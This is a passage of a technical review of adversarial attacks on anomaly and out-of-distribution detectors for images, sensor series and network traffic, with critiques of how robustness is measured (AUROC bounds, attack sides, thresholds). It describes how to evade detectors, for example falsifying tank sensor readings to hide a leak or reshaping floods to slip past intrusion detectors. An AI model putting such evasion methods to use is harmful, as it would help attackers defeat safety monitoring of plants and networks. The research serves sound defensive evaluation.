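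That advantage was much smaller in another of his tests, which used photographs of house numbers as the anomalies instead of CIFAR-10 images. The attack lowered AUROC from 0.994 to 0.345 with the plain distance and from 0.972 to 0.432 with the relative one. Averaging the scores of two networks helped with both distances. On the CIFAR-10 anomalies under attack, it raised AUROC from about 0.55 for either network alone to 0.69 with the plain distance, and from about 0.69 to 0.79 with the relative one. The attack followed the gradient of the averaged score, so the attacker had to find changes that fooled both networks at once.

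The resolution of the perturbed images mattered more than either of these choices. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and Fort's network needed them enlarged to 384. In his main experiment he perturbed the enlarged images, which gave the attack 442,368 values to set. When he perturbed the small images before enlarging them, the attack had only 3,072 values, and the enlargement smoothed the perturbation. At the same budget of 1/255, AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93 with the plain distance and from 0.97 to 0.90 with the relative one. An attacker who can only submit small image files is therefore much weaker, so a threat model for such a detector has to state whether the attacker perturbs images before or after they are resized.

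Fort's most fragile detector used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each image with the names of the normal and anomalous classes. With the sign adjusted so that higher means more anomalous, the score is the best match among the anomalous names minus the best match among the normal names. The gradient passes through only these two names at a time, and a miss attack can succeed by making the image resemble any one of the hundred normal classes. AUROC fell from 0.947 to below 0.10 with a perturbation of 1/255.

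### Nearest neighbours and patches

Many industrial detectors take this dependence on a few elements much further. They divide a picture into patches, compute features for each patch, and compare them with a memory bank of patches from normal images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* describes a detector of this type built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. If $p_j$ is the feature vector of patch $j$ and $\mathcal M$ is the memory bank, the patch score is

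$$a_j=\min_{q\in\mathcal M}\,d(p_j,q),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors. The image's anomaly score is the mean of the largest 1% of the patch scores. With 1,024 patches per image, the gradient passes through about ten of them, and each of those ten is compared with a single neighbour out of thousands.

Using the minimum distance to the normal patches as the score makes false alarms harder to produce. To lower a patch score, the attacker only has to approach one normal patch, but to raise it, the attacker has to move away from all of them. Suppose two reference patches lie at 0 and 10 along one feature dimension, and the attacked patch starts between them at 4. The gradient pushes it to 5, where its distance to the nearest reference is 5. Beyond that point, the reference at 10 is nearest and the distance falls, so the gradient pushes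 the patch back. The attack is stuck at 5 even if a slightly different route through the other feature dimensions would lead much further away.

Misses are harder to produce when the detector uses only the highest patch scores. A false-alarm attack needs to raise the scores of about ten patches, whereas a miss attack has to keep all 1,024 scores low. When a miss attack lowers the ten highest scores, other patches take their place and the gradient switches to a different part of the image, which can happen at every step of PGD.

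The few-shot study gets around both problems with a surrogate, a small network trained to predict a patch's distance to its nearest neighbour. Its training set consists of patches from 50 normal images that the detector has not used. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances exceeded 0.85 on held-out patches in every category. With $\hat a_j$ as the predicted distance, the attack uses PGD to maximise

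$$\hat L=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\hat a_j-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j\in A}\hat a_j,$$

where $N$ is the set of normal patches in the image and $A$ the set of defective ones. All the patches now contribute to the gradient, and the predicted distances change smoothly. The attacker needs to know where the defect is, but in a test the dataset supplies that information.

With four reference images per product and a budget of 8/255, twenty steps of this attack reduced AUROC from 0.975 to 0.258 on MVTec AD. AUROC also fell on two other collections of industrial images, from 0.912 to 0.249 on VisA and from 0.787 to 0.321 on MPDD.

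These figures probably understate the detector's weakness, because the loss does not match the image score. In a defective image, the attack lowers the scores of the defect's patches but raises those of the normal patches. Suppose the defect scores 0.9 and the other patches score 0.1, and the attack changes these to 0.2 and 0.6. The attack's loss has improved, but the highest score is still 0.6, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still flags the image. A miss attack should lower every patch's score. The surrogate was also trained only on normal patches, so its predictions for defective ones may be less reliable.

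Results for PatchCore, which also compares patches with a memory bank, suggest the same. Nafez and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, and its AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.991 to 0.039. PatchCore used a different feature network and a full training set, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two detectors' results comes from the attack.

### Anomaly maps

The patch scores also form a map of the image that shows an inspector where the defect is. An attacker may want to corrupt this map, for example to send the inspector to the wrong part of a circuit board. If $M_{ij}(x)$ is the anomaly score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, a natural objective is

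$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i,j}Y_{ij}\,M_{ij}(x'),$$

with $Y_{ij}=+1$ for normal pixels and $-1$ for defective ones. Nafez and colleagues use these signs, but in their printed update rule the sign multiplies the step at each pixel, outside the gradient. The two versions take the same step if each pixel affects only its own score. In a deep network each pixel affects many scores, so a tester should differentiate the signed sum.

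The sum can favor changes to normal pixels because they far outnumber defective ones. According to the few-shot study, 97% to 99% of the pixels in its three industrial collections are normal. If 98 pixels in a hundred are normal, raising the scores of all 98 by 0.01 improves the sum by 0.98, while lowering the scores of the two defective pixels by 0.4 each improves it by 0.8. The attack may therefore use most of its budget on the background and leave the defect visible. The surrogate loss avoids this by averaging normal and defective patches separately, which makes it better suited to attacking maps than to attacking the image score.

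Researchers often evaluate a map by its pixel-level AUROC, the probability that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Nafez and colleagues attacked the maps of ten published detectors at 8/255. The attacks lowered the detectors' pixel-level AUROC, averaged over eight collections of industrial and medical images, from between 0.910 and 0.977 to between 0.039 and 0.136. Normal pixels then usually scored higher than defective ones.

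### Density models

A density-based detector uses $s(x)=-\ln p(x)$. If $p$ is a single bell curve, this is half the Mahalanobis distance to its centre plus a constant, and the attack is the same. A more flexible model is the normalising flow, an invertible network $z=f(x)$ that reshapes the normal data into a standard bell curve. Its score is

$$s(x)=\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2-\ln\lvert\det J_f(x)\rvert+\text{constant}.$$

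The determinant measures how much the flow stretches space around $x$. The flow has to spread out regions crowded with normal data, so strong stretching indicates high density. A miss attack can reduce the score by moving $z$ towards the centre of the bell curve, or by moving $x$ to where the flow stretches space more.

In a one-dimensional flow, an anomaly at $z=3$, where the flow neither stretches nor shrinks distances, has a score of $9/2=4.5$ without the constant. The attacker moves the input to a place where $z=2.5$ and the flow doubles distances, which lowers the score to $3.125-\ln 2=2.43$. Moving $z$ accounts for 1.38 of the reduction and the stretching for 0.69.

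Flows are differentiable by design, so the attacker needs no surrogate. Many industrial detectors fit the flow to features from a separate image network rather than to pixels. The attacker then backpropagates through that network to the pixels, and only has to find an image whose features have a high likelihood under the flow, though the image can still show an obvious crack.

### One attack on five industrial detectors

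These scores look very different on paper, but a single attack defeated examples of several of them. In the toothbrush test mentioned earlier, Cao and colleagues put each detector's own score into the same PGD procedure at 2/255:

| Detector | What the score uses | AUROC before attack | AUROC after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-GAN | Reconstruction | 0.967 | 0 |
| SPADE | Nearest neighbours | 0.889 | 0 |
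| CFlow | Density of features | 0.853 | 0 |
| FastFlow | Density of features | 0.947 | 0 |
| CFA | Distance in adapted features | 1.000 | 0 |

The toothbrush category is one of fifteen in MVTec AD, and its test set is very small, with 12 good brushes and 30 defective ones out of the collection's 1,725 test images. AUROC therefore depends on only 360 pairs of one good and one defective brush. An AUROC of exactly zero is easier to obtain with so few images, since a single defective brush that still scored higher than a single good one would have prevented it.

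Broader tests give similar results, though seldom exactly zero. On BTAD, as reported earlier, CFA and FastFlow also ended far below chance at 2/255. The plain autoencoder that Lo and colleagues attacked at 2/255 averaged 0.032 over all fifteen MVTec AD categories. Nafez and colleagues attacked seven more recent detectors on the same fifteen categories, but with a larger budget of 8/255. None of the seven was designed to resist attacks, and their AUROC fell from between 0.980 and 0.999 to between 0.000 and 0.137. ReContrast, which reconstructs features instead of pixels, was the one that fell to 0.000. On VisA the same seven ended between 0.002 and 0.145.

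The toothbrush result therefore seems typical of undefended image detectors. The evidence that recent detectors fail under changes of 2/255 is weaker, because the tests covering the most categories allow changes four times as large.

### Prediction error in sensor series

Detectors for sensor data often predict the next reading from a window of past ones. If $w$ is the window, $F(w)$ the prediction and $y$ the actual reading, the score is

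$$s=\lVert y-F(w)\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla_w s=-2J_F^\top\big(y-F(w)\big),\qquad \nabla_y s=2\big(y-F(w)\big).$$

An attacker can thus change the past readings, which moves the prediction, or the current reading, which moves the target.

Suppose a model extends the line through the last two temperatures, so that after 20 and 21 degrees it predicts 22. The actual reading is an anomalous 23, an error of 1 degree. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.1 alters the past ones to 19.9 and 21.1. The model now predicts 22.3, and the error shrinks to 0.7. If the attacker also changes the current reading to 22.9, the error falls to 0.6. Changing the past readings reduces the error more than changing the current one here because the model amplifies changes in the trend.

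In a live series, the detector uses each reading to predict later ones, so changing a reading to hide an anomaly also alters the next predictions. A tester who perturbs each window separately ignores this and can give the same reading different values in different windows, which someone tampering with a real sensor cannot do.

*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) attacked three detectors of anomalies in sensor and server data, changing each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using one of the detectors, CLMPPCA, to monitor a satellite. CLMPPCA predicts the readings of ten subsystems, and forty steps of PGD multiplied its prediction errors by 5 to 42 across the subsystems. In one subsystem, the error rose from 0.081 to 3.391. Perturbations computed on a simpler substitute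 model still multiplied the errors by 2 to 26, so an attacker may not need to know the deployed model.

The raised errors stayed above the detector's threshold, so the alarm would be constant and the operators could not recognise a real fault. Tariq and colleagues told the developers, who reproduced the attack on the deployed system. The system was offline when the paper appeared.

For another detector, MSCRED, the paper reports that the F1 score fell from 0.890 to 0.492. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real anomalies, with recall, the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm. The paper attributes the fall to MSCRED flagging everything, but the table gives a recall of 0.50, and a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1. The satellite's prediction errors are better evidence because they measure the change in the score directly.

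All these attacks raise the error, so they mainly demonstrate false alarms. Tariq and colleagues include misses in their threat model, but raising the error of an anomalous window only makes it easier to catch. To hide a fault, the attacker has to reverse the attack's sign to lower the error, as in Goodge and colleagues' study. In the satellite test, PGD's step size was 0.1, as large as the whole budget, so each value could only make coarse jumps within its allowed range. Smaller steps might have raised the errors further.

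## When is a perturbed anomaly still an anomaly?

A miss attack reveals a detector error only if the altered input is still anomalous. If the attack has removed the anomaly, a low score is correct. People who test image classifiers seldom worry about this, because a change of 8 levels per pixel value will almost never turn a photograph of a dog into one of a cat. But anomalies can be much closer to normal inputs. A faint scratch may differ from the metal around it by only 6 levels, and a sensor that has just begun to drift may be off by a twentieth of a standard deviation.

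### The gap between normal and anomalous inputs

Suppose a scratch has a pixel value of 126 on a metal surface with a value of 120. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can set the scratch to 120, and it disappears. With a budget of 2/255, the attacker can at most darken the scratch to 124 and brighten the metal to 122, so a contrast of 2 levels remains.

Suppose an anomalous input $x$ and a normal input $n$ satisfy $\lVert x-n\rVert\le\epsilon$. The attacker can perturb $x$ into $n$, so no detector can catch this attack and also accept $n$. Perfect detection under miss attacks therefore requires a gap of more than $\epsilon$ between anomalous and normal inputs. If the tester also perturbs normal inputs, the gap must exceed $2\epsilon$, because an anomalous and a normal input $2\epsilon$ apart can both be perturbed to their midpoint.

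Azizmalayeri and colleagues likewise observe that attacking both groups effectively doubles the budget, and consider it more reasonable to attack one group at a time. Their results for one adversarially trained network fit the doubling closely. AUROC was 0.633 when both groups could change by 4/255, 0.613 when only the normal inputs could change by 8/255, and 0.648 when only the anomalous inputs could change by 8/255.

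An anomaly that has been erased from the input can still matter to the operator. If someone edits the photograph of a leaking capsule until the leak disappears, the capsule still leaks and the inspection has failed. But no program that sees only the edited photograph could have detected the leak, so a test of the detector should not count the miss as an error. In other settings, the input itself causes the harm, as with a command to a valve or a packet sent to a server, and a large enough change to the input removes the harm too.

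### Attacks that become harmless

*A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intruder who closes the valves of a water network to cut off a district. A valve's value runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). A small alteration to this value might hide the intrusion from the detector while the valves stay shut, but a large one might move the value to 1, and the water would keep flowing. Common robustness measures count both as successful attacks.

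To separate the two cases, the researchers train additional "support models" on the same data and use them to classify every altered sample that evaded the detector. If most of the support models classify a sample as normal, the researchers discard it as harmless. They reason that an adversarial perturbation exploits peculiarities of one model's decision boundary, whereas other models should also classify a truly normal sample as normal. Perturbations sometimes transfer between models, so the support models should differ greatly from the detector. The researchers used a random forest and XGBoost, both of which combine many decision trees.

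The test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 11 control variables, recorded every three minutes. A convolutional neural network and a recurrent one (an LSTM) learned to classify windows of five readings as normal operation or one of various faults. The attack moved values by 0.005 standard deviations per step and stopped once the network classified the sample as normal, or after 100 steps.

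| | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Altered samples that fooled the detector | 3,007,479 | 2,652,192 |
| Discarded after the vote | 462,023 (15%) | 270,110 (10%) |
| Kept as real misses | 2,545,456 | 2,382,082 |
| Median relative change in the kept samples | 1.110 | 0.601 |

The relative change is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the original sample. Perales Gómez and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more robust because fooling it took larger relative changes. But this measure excludes failed attacks. Of about 4 million anomalous samples, 64% ended as real misses for the convolutional network and 60% for the LSTM, so the convolutional network did slightly worse by attack success rate.

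A relative change above 1 is also very large. The researchers standardised every variable, so a perturbation as large as the sample could set all the readings to their training averages. A sample altered this much probably no longer describes the original fault, even if the support models flag it as anomalous.

The vote has weaknesses. The support models had F1 scores of 0.844 and 0.781, lower than the 0.976 and 0.929 of the networks they were used to judge. They probably misclassify some unaltered faults as normal too, so some of the discarded samples may still be dangerous. Running the same vote on unaltered faults would show how often this happens. Without that rate, the 15% and 10% are only rough estimates of how many attacks became harmless. The researchers warn that other support models could give different results. The method also needs labelled anomalies to train the support models.

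### What a sensor can plausibly report

A sample can look anomalous to every support model and still be one that the plant could never produce. Perales Gómez and colleagues point out that industrial data mix continuous values, discrete values and timestamps, often with rules that tie them together, and that the control system would discard an impossible sample as corrupt. A valid perturbation of sensor data therefore has to respect several limits:

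- **Range and type.** A valve opening stays between 0 and 1, a pump that is either on or off cannot be at 0.3, and timestamps stay in order.
- **Physical consistency.** Related readings have to agree, as when the level of a tank follows from what flows in and out.
- **Consistency over time.** A reading keeps the same value in every window that contains it, and a temperature cannot jump faster than the equipment can heat or cool.
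- **Timing and access.** The attacker has to compute each change before the detector receives the reading, cannot revise readings already delivered, and can change only the sensors under their control.

Suppose a tank with a base of 2 square metres leaks 20 litres a minute. Each minute, its level falls another 1 cm below what the flow meters predict. An attacker who hides the leak by falsifying the level sensor has to add 1 cm after one minute, 2 cm after two, and so on, so a budget of 5 cm runs out after five minutes. Adding a constant 20 litres a minute to the outflow reading would hide the leak indefinitely, unless the false reading conflicts with another sensor, such as one for pump speed.

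The tank leaks no matter which reading the attacker falsifies, so the plant remains anomalous. In the valve example, the attacker alters the command itself. Only changes to commands can make an attack harmless, so a tester should treat them separately from changes to measurements.

### What survives in network traffic

With network traffic, a tester can run the altered attack and see whether it still works. Han, Wang and colleagues did this in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2021). They replayed the original and altered versions of six attacks in a simulated network and compared their effect on the target, the amount of malicious activity, and the time taken.

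| Attack | Effect on target | Malicious activity | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 8 open devices found in both versions | 8,500 scans in both | 0.8 s, then 2.4 s |
| Port scan | 3 open ports found in both versions | 4,810 scans in both | 6.6 s, then 26.9 s |
| Password guessing | Not measurable | 60 attempts in both | 2.8 s, then 11.3 s |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed data) | Not measurable | Unchanged | 3.8 s, then 2.9 s |
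| SSDP flood | Not measurable | Bandwidth down 39% | Reflected in bandwidth |
| Distributed flood | Not measurable | Bandwidth down 36%, from 107 to 68 Mbps | Reflected in bandwidth |

Han and colleagues state that the effect stayed the same in all six cases, but they could measure it directly in only two. Their inference is reasonable for password guessing, because the same 60 guesses either include the right password or don't. It is less convincing for the two floods, whose purpose is to overwhelm the target. A server that can handle 80 Mbps would fail under the original distributed flood but survive the altered one. The altered traffic is still hostile, so a detector should flag it, but it may evade detection partly because it does less damage.

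### Budgets and the size of defects

Researchers can't check whether a perturbed photograph is still an anomaly by replaying it, as they can with an attack, so they rely on a small perturbation budget to keep it one. These budgets vary widely, and *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) alone uses three.

| Budget | In levels (0 to 255) | Normal images | Anomalous images | Used by |
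|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | Sound industrial products | Defective products | Cao and colleagues |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | Other photographs, noise | Bitterwolf and colleagues |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | House numbers | Photographs, noise | Bitterwolf and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 8 | CIFAR-10 photographs | Other image collections | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 8 | Sound industrial products | Defective products | Nafez and colleagues |
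| 0.3 | 76.5 | Handwritten digits | Letters, clothing, photographs, noise | Bitterwolf and colleagues |

Researchers usually justify these budgets by saying the perturbation is hard to see. Cao and colleagues chose 2/255 to keep it imperceptible, and Bitterwolf and colleagues describe changes of 0.01 as hardly visible. For defects, the contrast of the anomaly matters just as much. An attacker can darken a bright scratch and brighten its surroundings, which can erase a contrast of up to twice the budget if normal surfaces vary that much in brightness. This limit is 4 brightness levels at a budget of 2/255 and 16 at 8/255. The attacker may not need to remove the whole anomaly, since removing a fifth of it was enough in the earlier PCA example.

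Which anomalies an attacker can erase also depends on the norm. Cao and colleagues also use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2. A 3-by-3-pixel speck that differs by 8 levels in all three colours has an $\ell_2$ length of $(8/255)\sqrt{27}=0.16$, so the $\ell_2$ attacker can erase it. Under the 2/255 limit, the speck keeps at least half its contrast. A large stain of 10,000 pixels that differs by only 2 levels in all three colours has a length of 1.36. This is far beyond the $\ell_2$ budget, but the 2/255 attacker can erase the stain.

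To support the larger budget, Azizmalayeri and colleagues show sample images before and after an attack at 8/255. They judge by eye, without a panel of human judges, that the images have not changed perceptually, although the detection scores changed considerably. This is fairly convincing for CIFAR-10, because objects that fill much of the picture remain recognisable. However, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) finds that attacks in a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark produce some invalid images, which no longer fit their original label. Its human study had only three participants, so its estimate of how often this happens is uncertain.

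Perceptual similarity is not a reliable check for small defects. A photograph of a faintly scratched part looks almost the same with the scratch removed, so two perceptually similar images can have different labels. It is better to ask an inspector whether the defect is still visible.

The attacks reported earlier did not necessarily work by erasing defects, since there may be much easier ways to lower a weak detector's score. But the failures at 2/255 are more reliable evidence of detector errors than those at 8/255, because people can rarely see defects with a contrast below 4 levels well enough to label them.

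### When normal and anomalous inputs overlap

Some anomalies are indistinguishable from normal inputs even without an attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used letters from the EMNIST dataset as anomalies. They point out that even people cannot tell some letters, such as i and l, from digits. If the same image can be a letter or a digit, a detector has to give it the same score in either case, and no training method can make the detector robust on such images.

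AUROC can hide this overlap. Suppose one letter in 13 looks exactly like a 1, and one digit in ten is a 1. If a detector scores all these shapes above the other digits and below the other letters, its AUROC is 0.996. But any threshold low enough to catch every letter also flags every 1, and therefore 10% of the normal inputs.

A perturbation budget widens the overlap. One of the detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained to keep its confidence low around anomalous images gave these results:

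| Anomalous images | AUROC before attack | AUROC after miss attack at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Clothing | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Letters | 0.990 | 0.538 |

The detector and the budget were the same throughout, so the results differed because of the type of anomaly. Part of the loss on letters may be unavoidable, because some perturbed letters may have become digits, but AUROC can't show how large that part is.

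Experiments with people confirm that bounded changes can alter which digit an image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports an experiment in which 40 people labeled altered digits, and classifiers were then tested on the images whose human label had changed. Classifiers trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples tended to agree with the human labels less often. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found the same pattern earlier. Such training teaches a classifier to keep its answer everywhere within the budget, even where the correct answer has changed. Similarly, training a detector to flag everything within 8/255 of a faint scratch may teach it to flag clean metal.

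Overlap in the training data can cause the same kind of damage. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a large collection of web images as training anomalies for CIFAR-10. They removed the CIFAR images, but other pictures of the same kinds of objects remained. When they enforced low confidence around every training anomaly, AUROC against unattacked CIFAR-100 images was 0.700, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network. When they exempted the hardest 20% from the worst-case requirement, AUROC rose to 0.856.

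The normal and anomalous test sets can also overlap. Azizmalayeri and colleagues include a collection of bird photographs among the anomalies for CIFAR-10, which has its own bird class. They treat these photographs as difficult anomalies that a detector should still catch, but a detector that accepts a bird as a familiar kind of object is arguably right. Before any attack, one detector in their comparison, based on the relative Mahalanobis distance, reached an AUROC of only 0.760 on the birds but at least 0.95 on every other collection. Perales Gómez and colleagues avoided a similar problem by dropping three of the chemical plant's 20 faults, because earlier research had found them too close to normal operation.

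### Checks an evaluator can run

People can relabel the altered examples. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people labelled 500 altered digits, and the most common answer for each digit became its label. For industrial images, inspectors could accept or reject each part, with altered defects mixed among unaltered defects and good parts. The unaltered defects show how often inspectors miss defects anyway. If they accept 5% of the unaltered defects and 30% of the altered ones, the attack has hidden about a quarter of the defects they would otherwise have caught.

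If an attack fades the defect in an image, the tester should attack the original image again with a smaller budget, or forbid changes to the defect and a wide margin around it. If the detector then misses the defect, fading cannot be the reason. Removing the image from the results is not enough, because a different perturbation might have fooled the detector and left the defect visible.

A tester can use a simulator to relabel perturbed anomalies. For a simulated plant, the tester can feed the altered commands back into the simulation and check whether the plant leaves its safe operating range. For network floods, the replay should include a working server so the tester can check whether it still responds.

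The tester can group defects by their contrast with the surrounding surface. At a budget of 8/255, defects with a contrast below 16 intensity levels can vanish, while those above 32 keep at least half their contrast. Failures on defects above 32 levels indicate a real weakness in the detector, but failures confined to those below 16 may not. Measuring the distance to the nearest normal photograph is less useful, because differences in lighting and position can make even photographs of two defect-free parts far apart.

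For sensor data and traffic, the tester should build the physical and timing limits into the attack, for example by moving the sample after each PGD step to the nearest set of readings that the plant could produce. Filtering out impossible samples afterwards is easier, but it may discard every attack found and make a weak detector look robust.

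## What do the figures reported under attack measure?

Most papers summarize the scores under attack by recomputing AUROC on the perturbed inputs. The result depends on which inputs the tester perturbs as well as on the detector. It can also look acceptable for a detector that catches almost no anomalies at any threshold an operator would use.

### Worst-case AUROC and its two bounds

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, define worst-case AUROC by moving each anomalous input to the point within the budget that looks most normal to the detector. With higher scores meaning more anomalous, it is

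$$\Pr\Big(\min_{\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}s(z')>s(x)\Big),$$

where $x$ is a random normal input and $z$ a random anomalous one. The normal inputs stay unchanged.

Suppose a detector gives four normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and four anomalous inputs the scores 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. Only one of the 16 pairs is in the wrong order (3.5 against 4), so AUROC is 15/16. Suppose also that the budget allows an attacker to shift any score by up to 1.8. Lowering each anomalous score by 1.8 gives 1.7, 3.2, 4.2 and 5.2. These exceed one, three, four and four of the normal scores, so worst-case AUROC is 12/16.

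Finding the exact minimum score within the budget is usually infeasible for a deep network. An attack finds a point with a low score, but there may be a lower one. The adversarial AUROC is computed from the points the attack found, so it is an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. In the example, a weak attack that lowered each score by only 0.9 would give an AUROC of 14/16.

A proof establishes a value that the score cannot fall below anywhere within the budget, though the lowest score an attacker can reach may be higher. The guaranteed AUROC, computed from these values, is therefore a lower bound, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. If a proof showed only that no score can drop by more than 2.7, the guaranteed AUROC would be 9/16. The true value of 12/16 lies between the two bounds.

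The distance between the bounds varies widely. Meinke and colleagues computed both for their own detector, ProoD, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 0.01. Against CIFAR-100 images, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.461 and the adversarial AUROC was 0.468, so a stronger attack could have lowered the AUROC by at most 0.007. Against random noise, the two were 0.350 and 0.947. This larger gap could come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and they suspect the attack was weak.

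Even tight bounds apply only to the images tested. With 1,000 anomalous images, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.01, larger than the 0.007 gap for CIFAR-100. The two bounds should also come from the same images. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed guaranteed AUROC on full test sets, such as 20,800 letters, but adversarial AUROC on only 1,000 images from each set, so sampling error affects the comparison.

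A guaranteed AUROC of zero can mean only that no one has proved a higher bound. Meinke and colleagues enter zero for every detector without a usable bound, including an ordinary classifier. That classifier's adversarial AUROC was 0.007 against CIFAR-100, so it clearly failed there. Against noise it was 0.831, so the true worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 0.831.

Testers who run several attacks should keep the lowest score found for each anomaly. Suppose one attack can lower only the anomalous scores of 3.5 and 6, and another can lower only those of 5 and 7. Separately, the attacks give results of 13/16 and 14/16, but using the lowest score for each anomaly gives 12/16, so reporting only the more successful attack would overstate robustness.

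The AUROC also depends on how ties are counted. The usual version counts a tie as half, so a detector that gives every input the same score gets 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues also define a "conservative AUC", which counts ties as zero, as the formula above does. Suppose rounding gives 80% of normal inputs and every perturbed anomaly a score of exactly 0, while the other normal inputs score higher. The usual AUROC is then 0.4 and the conservative one is 0. The two versions agreed for every detector in their paper, but the researchers had come across models whose scores became indistinguishable because of rounding.

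### Attacks on one side or both

A tester can perturb the anomalous inputs, the normal inputs or both. Papers on OOD detection often call these settings "out", "in" and "in and out". In the eight-score example, with a threshold of 4.5, they give:

| | Normal scores | Anomalous scores | AUROC | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5, 5, 6, 7 | 15/16 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
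| Miss attack ("out") | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.7, 3.2, 4.2, 5.2 | 12/16 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| False-alarm attack ("in") | 2.8, 3.8, 4.8, 5.8 | 3.5, 5, 6, 7 | 12/16 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Both ("in and out") | 2.8, 3.8, 4.8, 5.8 | 1.7, 3.2, 4.2, 5.2 | 6/16 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The last three rows have the same detector and attacker strength, but AUROC is either 0.75 or 0.375. A paper that reported 0.75 under a miss attack therefore would not show that its detector is more robust than one with 0.6 under attacks on both sides.

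AUROC depends on the difference between an anomalous and a normal score. A one-sided attack can close a difference of 1.8, and a two-sided attack can close a difference of 3.6. Shifting only the anomalous scores by 3.6 would also give an AUROC of 6/16. Attacking both sides therefore has the same effect as doubling the budget of a one-sided attack, if doubling the budget shifts the scores twice as far. Real scores follow this rule only roughly, as in the results from Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported earlier.

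Published tests differ in both the side they attack and the budget:

| Test | Normal inputs | Perturbed inputs | Budget | Rough one-sided equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | CIFAR-100 | Anomalous | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Anomalous | 2.6/255 | 2.6/255 |
| Cao and colleagues | Industrial products | Both | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Each side alone, and both | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |

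The doubling affects AUROC but not the error rates at a fixed threshold. In the example, the miss attack causes three misses whether or not someone also perturbs the normal inputs, because the detector compares each score only with the threshold of 4.5. A two-sided AUROC measures performance against an attacker who hides every anomaly and disturbs every normal input. Few real attackers would need to do both, so the separate error rates are usually easier to relate to a threat.

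Researchers also disagree about whether to perturb normal inputs. Meinke and colleagues don't perturb them. They argue that a normal image with something like camera noise added is still normal, but that some other small perturbations are so atypical that the detector should arguably flag the result. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reply, in effect, that a suitably small perturbation doesn't change what an image shows, so the detector's answer shouldn't change either. Which view is right depends on what the alarm is for. A factory wants to keep a sound circuit board even if someone has tampered with its photograph, while a security team might want to be alerted to the tampering.

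Reporting only false alarms or only misses under attack can hide a trade-off. Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrated this by training a small network to separate normal from anomalous points in two dimensions. Perturbing the normal points during training widened the region the network accepted, which protects against false alarms. Perturbing the anomalous points tightened the region near them, which helped slightly against misses but could make false alarms easier to cause.

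### Why reversing the detector does not help

Flagging low scores instead of high ones would not fix the detector, even though its AUROC of 6/16 is below chance. The reversal would raise AUROC to 10/16 on the same perturbed inputs, but the attacker can respond by leaving every input alone, and the reversed detector's AUROC on the original inputs is only 1/16. If the attacker instead raises the anomalous scores by 1.8, the reversed detector's AUROC drops to zero.

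The same argument works for any detector. An attacker can always leave the inputs unchanged, so the reversed detector's worst-case AUROC is at most 1 minus the original detector's AUROC without an attack. Reversing a detector that works well on ordinary inputs therefore produces a very bad detector.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe almost all earlier defences as worse than random under attack at 8/255. A detector that scores inputs at random keeps an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack, because the attacker cannot influence its scores, but it is also useless when there is no attack. A detector whose AUROC falls from 15/16 on unaltered inputs to 6/16 under attack may still be worth running where attacks are rare.

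### Fixed and recomputed thresholds

An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the attack, but some common measures use a threshold set afterwards. *TriScore* (October 2026) reports the false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95), which requires a new threshold for each attack.

In the eight-score example, catching 95% of the anomalies means catching all four. Before the attack, this requires a threshold just below 3.5, and the detector also flags one normal input. After the miss attack, the threshold has to be just below 1.7, and the detector flags three normal inputs. The false positive rate rises from 25% to 75% although no normal input has changed. If the threshold stayed at 4.5, the detector would still raise no false alarms, but it would miss three of the four anomalies.

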